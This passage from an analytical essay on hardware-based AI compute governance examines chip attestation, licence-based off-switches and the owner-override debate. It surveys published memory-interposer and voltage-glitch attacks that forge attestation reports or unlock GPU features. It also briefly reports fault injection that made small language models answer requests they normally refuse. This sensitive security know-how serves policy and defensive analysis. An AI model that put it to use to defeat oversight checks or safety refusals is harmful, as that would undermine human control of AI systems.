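Most of this is untried at scale. Gloria Z notes that researchers have demonstrated some of the techniques with a small model inside a processor's TEE, but have not yet tested them with frontier models in commercial use. She sees no settled design for completeness, even at a known data centre. Harack and colleagues say that focused work might produce and deploy hardware outside the chip in as little as several months. That looks optimistic, since they also admit that many questions about the network scheme's difficulty,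 cost and time are unanswered.

### Nobody can fully inspect a finished chip

Ansari would apply the nuclear standard to chips too, requiring only that an attack leave evidence. Probing or editing thousands of chips one by one would be implausibly expensive even for a state, and inspectors could later find traces in a chip they cut open or a discrepancy in a registry. The IAEA similarly compares countries' accounts of their nuclear material with inspections, remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images. Chips are harder to track than uranium because they emit no radiation that border detectors could pick up.

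But Ansari considers a compromised supply chain the more serious threat from states. Somebody could insert a backdoor into every chip of a production run during design, manufacture or packaging. Tamper evidence gives no protection against this, because nobody needs to touch the chip after it leaves the factory, and an inspector who compared it with others from the same run would find them identical.

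Harack and colleagues say that nobody can feasibly verify the entire structure of a finished leading-edge chip, and that any technique that might work would destroy the chip. A verifier could sacrifice a few samples, but it would need the true design to compare them with, and vendors guard their designs closely. Gloria Z considers this lack of auditability the biggest problem with using TEEs for governance. A vendor could open its factory to an auditor, but then everyone else would have to trust the auditor.

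Inspecting a chip also can't reveal who else holds its keys, or whether the vendor has certified keys that belong to no chip. If the United States and China agreed to limit training runs, the American government could press Nvidia to certify extra keys, and China might then receive flawless reports about work that no GPU had done. The United States would have the same worry about Huawei, which makes AI chips in China. Gloria Z thinks relying only on vendors from one country would probably be unacceptable.

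Open designs are a partial answer because both governments could search them for flaws and backdoors. OpenTitan and Caliptra are published designs for a chip's root of trust. Google's Chromebooks already use an open design of this kind, and the FlexHEG proposal recommends OpenTitan or Caliptra for its guarantee processor. Gloria Z was pessimistic about open hardware until she saw how many companies were supporting it.

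A published design doesn't prove that the factory followed it, or that nobody copied the keys during production. The root of trust is also a small part of a GPU, and the vendor can keep the rest secret. Gloria Z suggests spreading trust across several parties by using more keys, or deriving each chip's key from a physically unclonable function. With the second method, a vendor wouldn't need to create the key, but somebody would still have to record which chips were genuine.

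Harack and colleagues propose moving important checks into simpler devices, which would avoid part of the problem. A network monitor doesn't need the most advanced manufacturing process, so the two sides could produce it together at an older factory. This follows Simmons's rule that each party should have to trust only what it contributed. This approach doesn't yet work for the neutral data centre, which needs fast chips to repeat the declared work. Joint guards could keep the owner away from those chips but could not remove a backdoor. Harack and colleagues describe jointly producing or verifying a leading-edge chip as an open problem.

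### Whether owners would let inspectors in

The main objection to this approach is that it needs access to places where owners may not want visitors. The Soviet Union objected to such access for decades. Chayes (2021), in *Arms Control and Verification*, recounts its resistance to an American demand for seven on-site inspections under a comprehensive test ban. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, the Americans thought promises to disarm were empty without adequate controls, while the Soviets thought inspections without disarmament amounted to spying. The treaty they signed in 1963 left underground tests legal.

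AI companies also have secrets to protect, and militaries have more. A smuggler, or a state outside the agreement, will not let inspectors in. Against them, this approach offers little beyond satellite images and intelligence. A licence check already built into a chip, however, would work without the owner's permission.

Harack and colleagues reply that AI inspections should be easier to accept than missile inspections. An inspector walking through a data centre would mostly see the layout, hardware and connections they came to check. States could keep AI servers away from military equipment, and the neutral data centre would reveal results without revealing models or data. For militaries that want to hide where their computers are, Harack and colleagues suggest studying data centres in shipping containers, which inspectors could check and then monitor after the owner moved them. Nuclear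 inspectors have accepted comparable limits, such as covers over sensitive equipment.

The number of visits could also stay manageable. There are millions of AI chips, so inspectors could not repeatedly examine them all. Harack and colleagues propose that inspectors check each site at the start, return after repairs or when the verifier raises a concern, and otherwise visit at random.

A state that refuses inspections can later accept them, as the Soviet Union did when it agreed to on-site inspections in the INF Treaty. Van der Vink and Paine describe how the two countries renegotiated verification for two nuclear-testing agreements between 1982 and 1990, which produced new procedures and changed attitudes about Soviet compliance. They also warn that opponents of a test ban misrepresented the uncertainties of seismic monitoring as a fatal flaw. A state that disliked AI inspections could misrepresent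 the weaknesses of seals and power meters in the same way.

The precedent is less encouraging about speed, since the INF Treaty came 24 years after the 1963 treaty. Harack and colleagues hope for a working system within a few years, but they accept that AI computing will remain largely unverifiable without political will.

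## The view that owners should keep final control of their chips

Some critics think nobody should build a licence check that works without the owner's permission. They argue that thieves and hostile states would try to take control of any mechanism that can overrule a computer's owner, and that the owner couldn't confirm what it does or remove it if it went wrong. Civil-liberties campaigners made much the same case about ordinary personal computers more than 20 years ago.

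### The owner override proposal

In the early 2000s, Microsoft and an industry consortium, the Trusted Computing Group, planned to add new security hardware to PCs. *Trusted Computing* (Schoen, 2003), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, analysed the plans. The hardware would isolate programs from each other, protect typing from spyware and lock stored files to the program that encrypted them. Schoen saw uses for all three features and directed most of the criticism at a fourth, remote attestation to outsiders such as banks and websites.

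Attestation helps an owner whose interests match the outsider's. If a virus altered a customer's software, the customer would want the bank to notice. But the bank could use the same report to turn away anyone not using Microsoft's browser. In 2003 users could get around such a rule by setting their browser to identify itself as Microsoft's. Some people did this when Microsoft's MSN site briefly refused to serve other browsers. A truthful report signed by hardware would have prevented this workaround. Schoen relayed a darker example from Lucky Green, in which a program receives a list of banned documents from an authority and refuses to display them.

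Developers replied that attestation was voluntary. Schoen thought this meant little if the services people needed would refuse anyone who declined.

In *Give TCPA an Owner Override*, Schoen proposed an "owner override" that would let an owner who was physically present make the PC's security chip sign measurements of the owner's choice instead of the real ones. A virus or a remote intruder could not use the override, so their changes would still show up in the reports. An employee using a company's PC could not use it either, because the company would hold the owner's credentials. Boing Boing's *Making trusted computing safe for Democracy* (2002) had described the idea a year earlier.

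Princeton CITP's *Fixing Trusted Computing* endorsed owner override as a way to remove most of the harm and keep most of the security. A 2003 Stanford CIS publication compared the override with another remedy, keeping attestation truthful and regulating its misuse. Its author was undecided, and guessed that lawyers would prefer regulation and technologists the override. Regulation could protect an owner from a software company, but it is less reassuring when the government that writes the regulations is also the outsider demanding the report.

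The Trusted Computing Group's members resisted the override, according to Schoen.

### Why one report cannot serve both sides

Suppose the company with 10,000 GPUs had an owner override on each of them. The GPUs' reports would still show if an intruder replaced the approved model, so the company would keep its protection. But the company could also start a forbidden training run and make every GPU report that it was running the approved model.

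What a verifier can learn from a clean report depends on a ratio:

*chance that an honest owner sends it ÷ chance that a cheating owner sends it.*

Suppose the verifier starts with a 10 percent suspicion that the company is cheating. If an honest owner always sends a clean report and only one cheat in 100 could forge one, a clean report is 100 times as likely to come from an honest owner as from a cheat, and receiving one cuts the suspicion to about 0.1 percent. If the owner has an override, every cheat can send a clean report too, so the suspicion stays at 10 percent however many reports arrive.

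A compromise in which the chip marks overridden reports would not help the owner. Schoen expected outsiders to treat a refusal to attest as highly suspicious, and they would treat the mark the same way. No attestation design can both let the owner change a report secretly and let the outsider detect the change.

Owner override would also remove the assurance that cloud tenants pay for. Schoen accepted that it would prevent people from sending data to an adversary's computer while controlling what the adversary did with it. Online games could not reliably check for cheating, and projects such as SETI@home could not reliably check for volunteers who returned false results. Confidential computing is a commercial form of that control over data on someone else's computer. If a cloud company could make an H100 misreport its firmware, the hospital in the earlier example could not safely send it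 patient records. Giving owners the final say over attestation therefore means giving up confidential computing in the cloud, or at least its protection against the operator.

In 2003 Schoen could reasonably decide that the override's benefits for competition and consumer choice outweighed the risk of cheating in games. Under an AI treaty, the report's whole purpose is to provide the assurance that the override destroys, and a company with 10,000 GPUs needs less protection than someone with one PC. The technical point therefore applies to AI chips, but the policy conclusion needs a separate argument.

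Owners may also get an override without anyone's agreement. Jordan Lampe, a reader of the Princeton post, asked why the industry group was needed, given the history of "mod chips", which people fit to games consoles to defeat their restrictions. An owner who extracts a GPU's attestation key does something similar.

### China's questions about the H20

The present dispute began with proposals from Washington. Representative Foster told Reuters about plans for a bill that would have regulators write rules for tracking exported chips and stopping unlicensed ones from starting up. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to discuss the H20, an AI chip the company sold in China. TRT World quotes the regulator as saying that American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and that American AI experts had revealed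 that Nvidia's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was mature. Fortune (2025) reported that the regulator demanded an explanation and supporting documents.

Nvidia replied that evening that its chips have no backdoors and give no one a way to access or control them remotely. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* explains that Chinese law does not usually treat a summons as a penalty.

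The regulator's public case relied on proposals and unnamed experts and did not mention any test of an H20. No one has shown that the switch Nvidia was asked about exists. China also has a commercial reason to discourage purchases of American chips. But the claim the regulator attributed to the experts is close to what supporters of on-chip governance say, since CNAS had argued in 2024 that much of the technology already existed.

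Nvidia also had no good way to prove its denial, because nobody can fully inspect a finished chip and much of the company's firmware is closed. Schoen also raised this problem, noting that a PC's owner could not tell whether the manufacturer had followed its published design, and that a maliciously built security chip could leak secrets through the attestation certificates.

The stronger governance designs would make inspection and repair even harder. An owner who opened a sealed enclosure to look for a backdoor would lose the GPU's signing key, and perhaps the GPU. Owners also could not fix a flaw they found in the licence check, because the chip runs only firmware the vendor has signed.

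### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Within a week of the summons, Nvidia published a longer statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. David Reber Jr., the company's chief security officer, wrote it, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). Nvidia issued the statement in English and Chinese, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* noted, and had reason to address both governments.

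Reber argued that a good security design has several layers so that no single fault can shut down a system, but a kill switch deliberately creates a fault that can. Reber called a kill switch "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and compared it to a car dealership keeping a remote control for a customer's parking brake. Reber rejected the comparison with remote wiping on smartphones because a phone's owner chooses and controls that feature.

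Reber's historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency promoted in 1993. It encrypted communications but let the government decrypt them with keys held in escrow. Researchers found fundamental flaws in the chip, and the provision for government access damaged users' confidence.

The Clipper example fits some proposals better than others. Clipper was for reading private communications, and an operating licence doesn't allow that. Reber also condemned "secret" backdoors, while the licensing designs are public and a buyer would know about the check. Some of the equipment listed as at risk, such as CT scanners and casino machines, is very different from the data-centre chips that the proposals mainly cover.

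The argument that a single fault could disable many chips is harder to dismiss. Suppose the 10,000 GPUs run on monthly licences with evenly spread renewal dates. If an attack on the regulator's computers stopped the regulator from issuing licences, about 333 GPUs would shut down every day and all of them would be idle within a month, even if the attacker never touched the data centre. A larger reserve of licences would keep the GPUs running for longer during such an attack, but it would also let a cheating owner keep using them for longer after the regulator refused to renew.

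Security researcher Chris Rohlf (2024), in a critique of the RAND and CNAS proposals, compared them to digital rights management, the technology that restricts what people can do with films and games they have bought. He expected states to try to steal the source code and to target the devices of the engineers who wrote it. CNAS had cited the iPhone as an encouraging precedent, but Rohlf expected attackers to spend far more on escaping export controls than anyone spends on unlocking a phone.

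Rohlf concluded that the mechanism would have to be nearly perfect to have lasting value. One memory-safety bug (a common programming error) could defeat every chip that shared it and would be hard to fix on chips an adversary holds. The controls would also fail if buyers could get equally capable chips without them. Rohlf noted that China had signalled plans for at least 18 semiconductor projects in 2024.

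Most of this criticism concerns whether the controls would work. An unreliable control is not necessarily dangerous to the owner, but the same flaw can make it both unreliable and dangerous. Code that can halt a GPU needs privileged access to it, so a bug in that code might help an outside attacker as well as an owner trying to avoid the licence.

### Consent and sovereignty in 2026

In 2025, Nvidia's alternative to hardware controls was software that customers run with their "knowledge and consent". Fleet Intelligence matched that description at first. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers* describes it as largely opt-in until 30 November 2026, when Nvidia announced the new requirement for foreign neoclouds. That announcement came less than 16 months after Reber's statement.

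Schoen (2003) predicted this kind of change in *EFF Comments on LT Policy on Owner/User Choice and Control 0.8*, warning that Intel's trusted-computing technology could reduce owners' control even if they had to opt in. Fleet Intelligence is not a kill switch, and Nvidia has not contradicted its promise about kill switches. But a company in Malaysia that needs Nvidia's chips has little choice about installing Fleet Intelligence.

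Governments can also object to foreign control of computers on their territory even if the mechanism is secure. Ansari lists sovereignty concerns among the main threats to governing AI through chips. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips in other countries. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures to protect its "national sovereignty, security and development interests", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). An American licence check inside GPUs in Shanghai would probably provoke a stronger reaction than those rules, which do not put anything inside a chip, and would give Chinese companies another reason to buy chips from Huawei.

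### How far the replies go

Supporters of licensing respond to the fear of spying by pointing out that a licence need not send any data out of the chip, as in Petrie's offline design. This is a good answer for owners worried about leaks, but it doesn't help those worried about being switched off. Such a licence also gives the verifier no information about what the GPU computed. If the regulator wants the chip to output proof that old licences are used up, a signed location or a fresh random number, owners again have reason to worry that the output contains hidden data.

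Several governments could share the power to approve licences, which would prevent one of them from misusing it alone. But they would also have to decide how many signatures each licence needs. If six governments each hold a key, the choice has these effects:

| Signatures required | Keys a thief must steal to forge a licence | Governments that can block every licence by refusing |
| --- | --- | --- |
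| 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 1 |

The last two columns always add up to seven, so each extra protection against forgery makes a shutdown easier. A state that feared three of the other governments would reject a rule of four signatures. If it insisted on the power to approve its own chips alone, that power would be an owner override. Sharing the keys might be acceptable in a treaty, where the parties can negotiate the numbers. It does not suit export controls, because the United States would hardly give China a share in deciding which smuggled chips may run.

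The most damaging reply to Nvidia's position is that vendors already have this power. An Nvidia GPU runs whatever firmware Nvidia signs, so the company could already write firmware that disables the chip, and its signing key is already a single point of failure. Owners who accept that dependence have less reason to call a licence key an entirely new danger.

An owner can usually decline a firmware update, and a GPU that works today will keep working if Nvidia does nothing. A GPU that needs a licence will stop working unless the licensing authority renews it. The authority therefore has more power over the owner than a vendor has now, even if both rely on the same kind of signature.

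Nvidia's phrase "a gift to hackers" fits a remote kill command better than it fits expiring licences. With a kill command, someone who stole the key could shut down GPUs directly. With expiring licences, a stolen key would mainly let GPUs run without permission, which is bad for the regulator but not for the owners. An attacker who wanted to stop the GPUs would have to interrupt the supply of licences, and owners could prepare for that by keeping a small reserve of licences. Expiring licences therefore answer part of Nvidia's objection, though owners would still depend on a regulator that might refuse to renew them.

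Owners could keep final control and still accept some verification. Rerunning reported work in a neutral data centre, for instance, would still catch many false reports. Vendors can also pressure owners without any control inside the chip. Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that Nvidia had stopped supplying the Malaysian data-centre operator Megaspeed in June 2025 after Megaspeed resisted inspections (The News International, *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says*, 2026). A supply cut denies an owner future chips but does not disable the ones it already has.

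## What owners can do with physical access, power and cooling

A company that has lost its supplier still has its GPUs, along with tools, electricity and as much time as it wants. The four views first differ on whether that is enough to defeat a chip. CNAS and Petrie concede that a well-resourced attacker could do it, but Petrie expected physical attacks to need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat. Since September 2025, academic researchers have published four attacks on protected servers that each needed less than $1,000 of equipment. All four exploit the connection between the processor and its memory.

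### What encrypted memory gives away

A server's main memory comes in modules that plug into sockets on the motherboard. Anyone who can open the case can put a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a module and its socket and record the data passing through. If the data belongs to a protected virtual machine, the interposer records only ciphertext.

Current server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data written to the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Suppose one address holds a yes or no answer, and yes always appears as 7F3A and no as C210. Someone who records C210 can't decrypt it, but if they know the answer was no the last time C210 appeared, they know it is no again. Probabilistic encryption avoids this by mixing a fresh random value into every write, so the same answer produces a different ciphertext each time.

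An observer needs little more than yes-or-no answers to recover a secret key. To sign a report, a program multiplies a fixed point on a mathematical curve by a secret number. To save time, it splits the number into small groups of bits and looks up each group in a table of precomputed results. With four bits per group, the table has 16 entries and a 256-bit number needs 64 lookups. An observer who has learnt what each entry looks like when encrypted can recognise which one the program fetches at each lookup, and so work out the secret number. The observer can then calculate the signing key from that number and the signature.

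Intel's memory encryption was stronger when it was designed against the computer's owner than it was later, when the customers were cloud tenants. Software Guard Extensions (SGX), an older Intel TEE, protects a single program rather than a whole virtual machine. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (Goodin, 2025) explains that Intel first put SGX in personal computers, partly to stop their owners from building devices to copy films. That version protected only a few hundred megabytes, so it could use probabilistic encryption. It also detected when someone had replaced new data with old. Server chips had to protect as much as a terabyte, and Intel dropped both defences to keep them fast.

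This helps the case for new hardware. The weakness comes from the size of a tenant's workload, and a licence check or a FlexHEG guarantee processor handles far less secret data. Either could keep its keys in on-chip memory, where an interposer can't reach them, or use the stronger encryption for the small amount of data it stores off the chip.

### Keys taken from fully updated servers

Battering RAM, an attack developed at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, became public at the end of September 2025. Its interposer, which KU Leuven says costs less than 50 euros, gave the researchers access to protected memory on both Intel and AMD servers. The same team had published a related attack, BadRAM, in 2024, and both vendors had issued fixes. The new device got past those fixes because the flaw is in how the hardware encrypts memory.

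WireTap, an attack from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, appeared at about the same time. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the attack's interposer only observed traffic, cost less than $1,000 in second-hand parts and let the researchers extract an SGX attestation key.

Both attacks worked on servers with DDR4 memory. The latest machines use DDR5, which is faster and harder to record, but about a month later, in October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues at the same two American universities published *TEE.fail*, an attack that works on DDR5. They report that hobbyists could build the equipment for under $1,000 with tweezers, a simple soldering iron and outdated laboratory instruments. In 2020, a research team had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000.

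The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system. That is an obstacle for a disgruntled technician, but the owner already has it. Goodin reports that the researchers built one version of the device small enough to fit in a 17-inch briefcase, for smuggling into a data centre, and a larger one for people attacking servers they run themselves. Once the attacker has the key, they don't need to connect the device again.

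Chuang and colleagues extracted the key that an Intel server uses to certify its attestation keys. Intel's checks rated the server "UpToDate", their highest level of trust, so a missing patch doesn't explain the failure. With the stolen key, the researchers could certify their own attestation keys and sign any report they liked, even one that didn't come from an Intel machine.

AMD's newest server processors hide a protected virtual machine's ciphertext from the hypervisor, a defence AMD added after earlier software attacks. The interposer gets around this by reading the ciphertext off the wires. Chuang and colleagues used it to extract signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, inside a protected virtual machine, even though the library was running code that takes the same time whatever the key. This breaks the tenant's secrecy on AMD, which is serious for the hospital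 but matters less to a verifier than the forged Intel reports.

### Borrowed GPU reports

The team also tested Nvidia's confidential computing. They ran two applications, a programming notebook and a chat interface for a language model, on ordinary unprotected hardware, but both still passed Nvidia's attestation check.

Chuang and colleagues could obtain a valid report from a GPU in a different computer and present it as their own, without extracting the GPU's fused key, breaking its secure boot or forging its signature. This was possible because Nvidia's report shows that a genuine GPU somewhere is running the right firmware in the right mode, but isn't tied to the virtual machine that presents it. They forged an Intel report for the rest of the machine, and pointed out that they didn't need to own a GPU at all.

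A careful verifier could make borrowing harder. Each report carries a certificate for one particular GPU, so a verifier with a list of the company's 10,000 GPUs could require them all to respond in the same minute, which would prevent one GPU from passing for two. Nvidia could also tie each report to a particular host.

Neither measure would deal with the forged Intel report, which is the greater problem for governance. The processor's report identifies the program in the protected virtual machine, while the GPU's report covers only the GPU's firmware and settings. An owner could run a forbidden training job on a genuine H100, with current firmware and confidential mode on, and show the verifier a forged processor report naming the approved program. The GPU's own report would be true, so the owner would have no reason to borrow another GPU's report or attack the GPU's key.

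Designs for verifying AI work share this dependence. *PAL*M* (2026) describes a way to attest properties of large generative models, which is close to what a verifier would want. It treats the H100 as trusted and uses Intel's reports for everything around the GPU. Its threat model excludes interposers on the memory bus and physically swapped GPUs.

### A forged report with no stolen key

A vendor can revoke a stolen key if someone notices the theft. The most recent of the four attacks leaves the vendor nothing to revoke. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an interposer that drops some of the processor's writes to memory, so the old contents remain in place of the new ones.

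Server chips no longer provide probabilistic encryption or "freshness", the guarantee that encrypted data in memory are also current. If someone blocks a write to memory, the old data stay there and can still be decrypted with the key, so the processor can't tell that the new data are missing.

On Intel servers, the researchers used this to change the recorded identity of a virtual machine they controlled. The processor then signed a report that described their machine as a trusted one. The report was valid and came from a genuine processor that still held its key. This is nearly the verifier's worst case, because the person running the virtual machine also has physical access to the server. Intel offers a stronger setting that uses cryptography to check the integrity of memory, but it did not prevent this forgery.

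The parts for one interposer cost $159 if someone builds ten, not counting labour or research. De Meulemeester and colleagues say it takes minutes to install and runs at the memory's normal speed. Earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the memory down, which might have made them detectable. The researchers told Intel and AMD before publishing.

| Attack | Year | Memory | Equipment | What it gave the attacker |
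| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Battering RAM | 2025 | DDR4 | Under €50 | Access to protected memory on Intel and AMD servers |
| WireTap | 2025 | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | An Intel SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail | 2025 | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | The power to sign any Intel report; a tenant's keys on AMD |
| DDRop | 2026 | DDR5 | $159 in parts | A false Intel report with a genuine signature |

None of these devices can monitor the H100's HBM, because it has no socket to plug them into, so the GPU has resisted them better than the CPU beside it.

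### What the vendors promised and what they replied

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), an announcement published with the research, says the findings don't change Intel's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company does not plan to provide mitigations because it also considers these attacks out of scope. Nvidia told Goodin that physical controls, added to protections such as Intel's, reduce the risk to GPUs.

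An Intel spokesman told Goodin that fully protecting memory against physical attack involves significant trade-offs in the total cost of owning a server. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no update could change the encryption engine in processors it has already sold. As a stopgap, the researchers suggest that software put a changing counter next to each piece of data so that the ciphertext stops repeating. They would add a 64-bit counter to every 64 bits of data, doubling the memory needed for whatever a tenant protected this way. The counters would not stop DDRop, which doesn't read the ciphertext.

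The vendors' replies are consistent with their published threat models, but those models are easy to miss. NVIDIA's *Protecting Sensitive Data and AI Models with Confidential Computing* states that a TEE blocks access by cloud providers "or anyone with physical access to the servers". NVIDIA's current documentation describes an arrangement for AI laboratories that keeps the infrastructure's owner outside the trust boundary while the work runs. Goodin found similar assurances from Meta, Signal and Anthropic, and counted more than a dozen other organisations whose claims were confusing, misleading or false. Some of these organisations add their own protections. Meta said its WhatsApp service has measures to stop TEE.fail attackers from impersonating its servers, though it didn't dispute that the attack could take secrets from the AMD TEE.

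The confidential H100 system depends on Intel or AMD processors. Nvidia's threat model covers interposers that record bus traffic, but Intel's and AMD's exclude interposers on the memory bus. A buyer who reads only Nvidia's threat model could easily conclude that the whole server resists interposers.

Security experts disagree with the vendors about whether the exclusion is reasonable. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, grants that the attacks need physical access but says this is "exactly the threat model" that enclaves are supposed to protect against. HD Moore, founder of the security company runZero, made the same complaint to Goodin. Rob Stubbs, a reader of Schneier's post, defended the technology as useful against malicious software on the same system, but thought physical protection would need the anti-tamper mechanisms found in banks' security modules. Both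 Schneier's and Stubbs's positions imply that a verifier can't rely on a standard server TEE to stop an owner with a few hundred dollars to spend.

Some blockchain networks have already learnt this, and they are the nearest thing to a live trial of the verifier's problem. They let strangers run servers, and they relied on attestation to keep those strangers honest. Chuang and colleagues showed that a dishonest operator could join BuilderNet, which assembles blocks for the Ethereum currency, then read confidential orders and profit from them. On Secret Network, with a market value of $57 million, they extracted a node's private key and used it to obtain the master key that protects the whole network's data. (They attacked copies of these systems, not the live networks.)

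Secret Network responded by admitting only servers on a list of known operators. Other projects have begun checking that a server is in a reputable cloud company's data centre. Both remedies rely on someone trustworthy to guard the hardware. Daniel Genkin, one of the researchers, told Goodin that a user otherwise can't tell a reputable facility from "an attacker's basement". A treaty verifier knows where the data centre is, but the suspect runs it. The remedy therefore works for a treaty only if the verifier helps to guard the building, as Harack and colleagues propose for their neutral data centre.

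### How a disturbed chip skips a check

The memory attacks leave the processor working as designed, but an owner can also use fault injection to make a chip malfunction. *FATCAT* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) lists voltage and clock disturbances, electromagnetic interference and laser light as ways to do this.

A chip's circuits need a little time to settle on each result before the clock signal triggers the next circuit to read it. If the voltage drops, they settle more slowly, and if the clock runs fast, they have less time, so in both cases the next circuit may read a wrong value. Most such errors crash the chip or have no effect, but an error at the moment secure boot decides whether to run the firmware can make it accept firmware it should have rejected. An attacker can therefore get firmware with an invalid signature to run without forging a valid one, even if the cryptography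 has no flaws.

The owner is in the best position to cause such an error, because it supplies the chip's power, can restart the chip at will and loses little when an attempt fails. Suppose a disturbance works once in 10,000 tries and the chip can restart every ten seconds. The owner's automated rig would take about 28 hours on average to succeed, while an intruder with five minutes at the server would get only 30 tries.

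Temperature is a cruder tool, because a chip takes seconds or minutes to heat up or cool down, while a check takes a tiny fraction of a second. An owner can use it to narrow the chip's margin for error, so a smaller electrical disturbance is enough to cause a fault. Cold also makes ordinary memory modules keep their contents longer after the power goes off, sometimes long enough for the owner to move the modules to another machine. Encryption helps against this because the modules contain only ciphertext. AMD told Goodin that its protection can mitigate such offline attacks, unlike attacks that use an interposer on a running server.

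In *VoltPillager*, a peer-reviewed study from the University of Birmingham, Chen, Vasilakis and colleagues (2021) built a device for about $30 that took control of the voltage supplied to an Intel processor. By changing the voltage, they caused errors that let them recover cryptographic keys from programs protected by SGX. Intel had already blocked an earlier version of the attack that changed the voltage through software. It declined to address the physical version, saying that opening the case and tampering with the hardware was outside the threat model for SGX.

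In the same year, Buhren, Jacob and colleagues at the Technical University of Berlin reported in *One Glitch to Rule Them All* that they had disturbed the voltage of AMD server processors during start-up and got their own code running on the small security processor that acts as the root of trust. This gave them keys for forging attestation reports, and they could use those keys against a tenant on a different server.

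Fault injection takes work even though the parts are cheap, because somebody has to find the right disturbance and timing for each model of chip. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), a study of AMD's attestation secrets, describes attacks on memory as generally less demanding, so an owner who could do either would probably attack the memory first.

### What sensors and repeated checks can do

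Repeating a check is the simplest defence. If the chip makes two checks that each need a separate disturbance, and each disturbance works once in 10,000 tries, an attacker would get past both about once in 100 million tries. At ten seconds a try, 100 million tries would take about 32 years.

The calculation assumes that the attacker doesn't improve. If practice raises the success rate for a single disturbance from one in 10,000 to one in 100, defeating two checks becomes as likely as defeating one was before, and the attack takes 28 hours again. Designers therefore add random delays, which make it harder to time the disturbance. They can also represent "accept" by a long fixed pattern instead of a single bit, so that a random error nearly always produces something the chip rejects. Another option is to run two copies of a circuit side by side and check that their outputs match.

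Sensors can detect abnormal voltage, clock speed or temperature and stop the chip. They are hard to use on a GPU because its power demand varies so much. When a B200 goes from idle to 1,200 watts, its supply voltage dips even without an attack. Engineers have to set the threshold low enough to tolerate those dips, and an attacker can look for a disturbance that doesn't cross it. A tighter threshold would cause false alarms, which are also a problem for designers of sealed enclosures. Sensors on the power supply may also miss an electromagnetic pulse, which reaches the circuits through the air.

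A check is also harder to beat if it repeats while the chip is running. Secure boot checks once and then lets the chip run until the next restart, so one successful disturbance could give an attacker months of use. If a licence check repeats throughout the run, even an attacker whose disturbance worked 99 percent of the time would get through 100 checks in a row only 37 percent of the time, and one failure stops the chip. But repetition helps only if the check is in circuits that the firmware can't alter. Otherwise, an attacker who got false firmware past secure boot could leave the later checks out. Petrie's firmware licence has that weakness, which the embedded off-switches were designed to avoid.

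### What owners did to GPUs in 2026

Two results published in November 2026 concern Nvidia's GPUs. Before then, supporters of existing GPUs could say that nearly all the evidence came from CPUs.

Horvath and colleagues used electromagnetic pulses to make small language models answer requests they normally refuse, without changing the stored model. The models ran on Nvidia's Jetson chips, which combine a processor and a GPU for use in robots. In their threat model, the attacker may be the person who holds the device. Their main experiments used laboratory equipment, but they confirmed that a kit costing under $1,000 also causes faults in one of the chips. The Jetson encrypts its external memory but by default doesn't check the memory's integrity, so it can't detect data corrupted by a pulse. These are small chips with exposed memory, so the result doesn't transfer directly to an H100.

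The other result, from a hobbyist, bears more directly on governance. *Using voltage glitching to unleash the A100 in my mining card* (Kate, 2026) describes work on the CMP 170HX, a card Nvidia sold for mining cryptocurrency. It contains the same silicon as the A100, the data-centre GPU that preceded the H100. To make the cheaper product, Nvidia permanently set tiny fuses in the chip that disabled parts of it. Buyers could use only 8 of the roughly 80 gigabytes of memory physically present.

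Kate disturbed the voltage to set further fuses that the vendor never intended an owner to touch, and some of them lifted restrictions. The card then had 80 gigabytes of usable memory and could exchange data with a second card over NVLink. It also had 124 computing units, against 108 on a retail A100, and was 18 percent faster in one arithmetic test. Amir (2026), in *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX*, cautions that the claim that the card beats an A100 rests on that test alone. The unlocking itself is less in doubt, because Krohn (2026), in *FACEB13D exploit*, a talk at a hacker conference in September, had already described recovering 64 gigabytes and the full computing performance of the same card. Kate informed Nvidia before publishing and says that another researcher had found the same flaw independently.

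Kate defeated a limit that the vendor had built into the hardware to make a chip less capable than its silicon allowed. If a vendor weakened a chip for export in the same way, a buyer might be able to restore the lost capability. Kate did not extract an attestation key, and the A100 generation never had the H100's full confidential mode. No published attack appears to have taken the fused key from an H100 or a Blackwell GPU.

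Kate also concludes that chips should be designed so that a blown fuse only ever adds restrictions, because nobody can practically restore it. On this chip, some blown fuses removed restrictions. Petrie's proposal to count used licences by blowing spare fuses happens to follow Kate's rule, because an owner who blew extra fuses would only use up future licences. A designer who assumed that owners can't blow fuses might not notice whether a design follows the rule.

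### The record of smart cards

The designers of all these chips chose not to defend against some or all physical attacks. Devices whose designers expected the holder to attack are a fairer test of whether someone with physical possession can always defeat the security. Smart cards are the oldest example. A pay-television card holds a key that its subscriber would like to copy for friends, and a bank card may be stolen by a thief who wants to break into it.

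In *Tamper Resistance*, Anderson and Kuhn (1996) surveyed attacks on pay-television cards and other security processors and concluded that attackers routinely broke smart cards. They thought designers should plan for cards to fail.

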